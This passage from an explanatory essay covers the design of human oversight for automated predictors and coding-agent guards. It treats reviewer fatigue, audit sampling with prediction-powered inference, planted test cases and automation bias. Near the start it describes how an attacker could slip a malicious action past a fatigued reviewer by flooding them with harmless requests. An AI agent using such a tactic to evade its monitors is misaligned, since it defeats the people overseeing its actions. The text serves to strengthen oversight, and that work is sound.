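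Asking the reviewer fewer questions helps only if the guard is good at telling which actions are risky, as a simpler example shows. Suppose that ten of 100 actions are dangerous, spread evenly through the day, and that the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the reviewer checks all 100, they catch between five and six of the dangerous ones. If the guard sends only 40 actions but these include nine of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches between eight and nine. If the guard picks its 40 at random, they include only four dangerous actions on average, and the reviewer catches fewer than four.

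Under the same model, an attacker could hide one malicious action behind many harmless requests that tire the reviewer. If the guard sends 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless requests give the malicious action about a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 requests before the reviewer starts to miss anything.

Turan did not test any of this on people. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and the harm from excessive questions follows from it. One person decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. The testers who missed more of Anthropic's planted commands later in their sessions provide some support for the general idea, but their results don't show which level is safest. The model also leaves out breaks, which might restore much of a real reviewer's attention.

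### Audit samples

A reviewer who can't examine every case can still measure how often the predictor departs from their own judgement. An audit sample is a set of randomly chosen cases on which a person gives a verdict without seeing the forecast. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines such a sample with forecasts for a much larger number of cases. For an approval rate, the estimate is

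corrected rate = average forecast over all cases + average of (human verdict − forecast) over the audited cases

where approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

Suppose a predictor approves 60% of 100,000 cases, and people audit 500 of the 100,000. The predictor approves 30 audited cases that people refuse, and refuses 10 that people approve. They disagree on 8% of the audited cases, and people approve 20 fewer than the predictor, a difference of 4 percentage points. The corrected approval rate is therefore 60 − 4 = 56%.

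The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the audited differences. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the variance of the differences is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The 95% margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0784/500), or 2.5 points. If we used only the 500 human verdicts, the variance would be 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.2464 and the margin would be 4.4 points. People would have to judge about 1,570 cases to get a margin of 2.5 points from their verdicts alone.

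The method doesn't assume an accurate predictor. A poor predictor makes the audited differences vary more, which widens the margin. With the same 4-point gap, the forecasts stop being useful when the predictor and the people disagree on about a quarter of cases.

The correction fails if auditors see the forecast. If seeing it made them drop half of their disagreements, they would refuse 15 cases that the predictor approves and approve 5 that it refuses. The estimate would become 58% and its margin would narrow to about 1.7 points, so the interval would no longer include the true rate of 56%. If the auditors always deferred, they would find no disagreements and confirm the predictor's 60%.

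An accurate estimate of the approval rate doesn't correct individual cases either. If the 8% disagreement rate holds across all 100,000 cases, people would have decided about 8,000 of them differently, and the audit identifies only 40 of those. A bank can use the estimate to check whether its system is too lenient, but the estimate doesn't help a customer whose payment the system wrongly refused.

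As with Christiano's biased coin, 100 reviews without a disagreement can't rule out a disagreement rate of about 3%, or 3,000 of the 100,000 cases. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews without a disagreement.

An organisation can audit more dangerous kinds of case more often and give each audited case less weight in the overall estimate, but it still has to select cases at random within each kind. Reviewers who choose cases that look interesting may find more errors, but they can't use those cases to estimate the error rate for the rest.

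### Planted test cases

Auditors compare the predictor with people, but the people may be missing things too. Airports test their baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Since the airport knows which bags contain planted images, it can measure how often screeners catch them during ordinary work. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used the same method.

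Planted cases also make threats less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looking for objects in a simplified version of baggage screening missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Planted cases can also help with motivation. In the earlier example, an employer had to pay $1,000 per error caught when errors were rare, but $20 is enough if one case in 20 contains a planted error.

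A small number of tests gives only a rough measurement. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted errors has a measured rate of 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The result also applies only to errors like those in the test. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the kinds of error planted in the test but only 20% of other kinds. If real errors are split equally between the two, the reviewer catches 57.5% of them.

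Testing can widen this gap. If inserted images repeat or have slightly unnatural edges, screeners can learn to recognise the test images rather than real threats. Rewarding screeners for catching planted cases encourages this, and their scores rise even if they are no better at finding real weapons. A reviewer of coding agents could similarly learn to look for one conspicuous command and pay less attention to whether an ordinary deletion exceeds what the user authorised.

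Frequent planted cases may also change how readily people raise an alarm. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes a similar concern about software that sorts mammograms by risk. If a radiologist's list contains an unusually high share of cancers, their threshold for flagging a case might shift without their noticing. Organisations should therefore count false alarms as well as the errors people catch. They can also vary the tests, base them on recent real errors, and include harmless cases that look equally suspicious.

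### Time, skill, independence and power

All of these designs need reviewers with enough time, and considered verdicts take the most. At ten minutes per case, auditing 500 cases takes 83 hours and auditing 3,000 takes 500 hours. An organisation that allows ten seconds per case can still collect 3,000 verdicts, but it will learn only how well the predictor matches people's quick verdicts.

Reviewers also need the skill to judge a case without help. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller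 study with nine readers, in which false AI findings strongly influenced the inexperienced readers but did not change how often the very experienced ones read a scan as normal.

Using AI may gradually weaken that skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, sending reviewers fewer cases has a drawback, because it reduces their practice as well as their fatigue. Reviewers who decide first get practice on every case they see.

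Independence is easiest to protect when some reviewers never see the forecast. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. For 152,970 women, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software, and the other could not see its results. Hiding the results protects the second reading better than asking a radiologist to ignore them, though one who uses the software on other days may still have learned from it.

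Finally, the human verdict has to be able to change what happens. In the German programme, one radiologist's suspicion is enough to send a case to the joint meeting, whatever the software or the other radiologist concluded. Audits don't change outcomes by default, because the system has usually acted on a case before anyone reviews it. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance what rate of disagreement is too high, and give someone the authority to suspend the predictor if an audit finds that rate.
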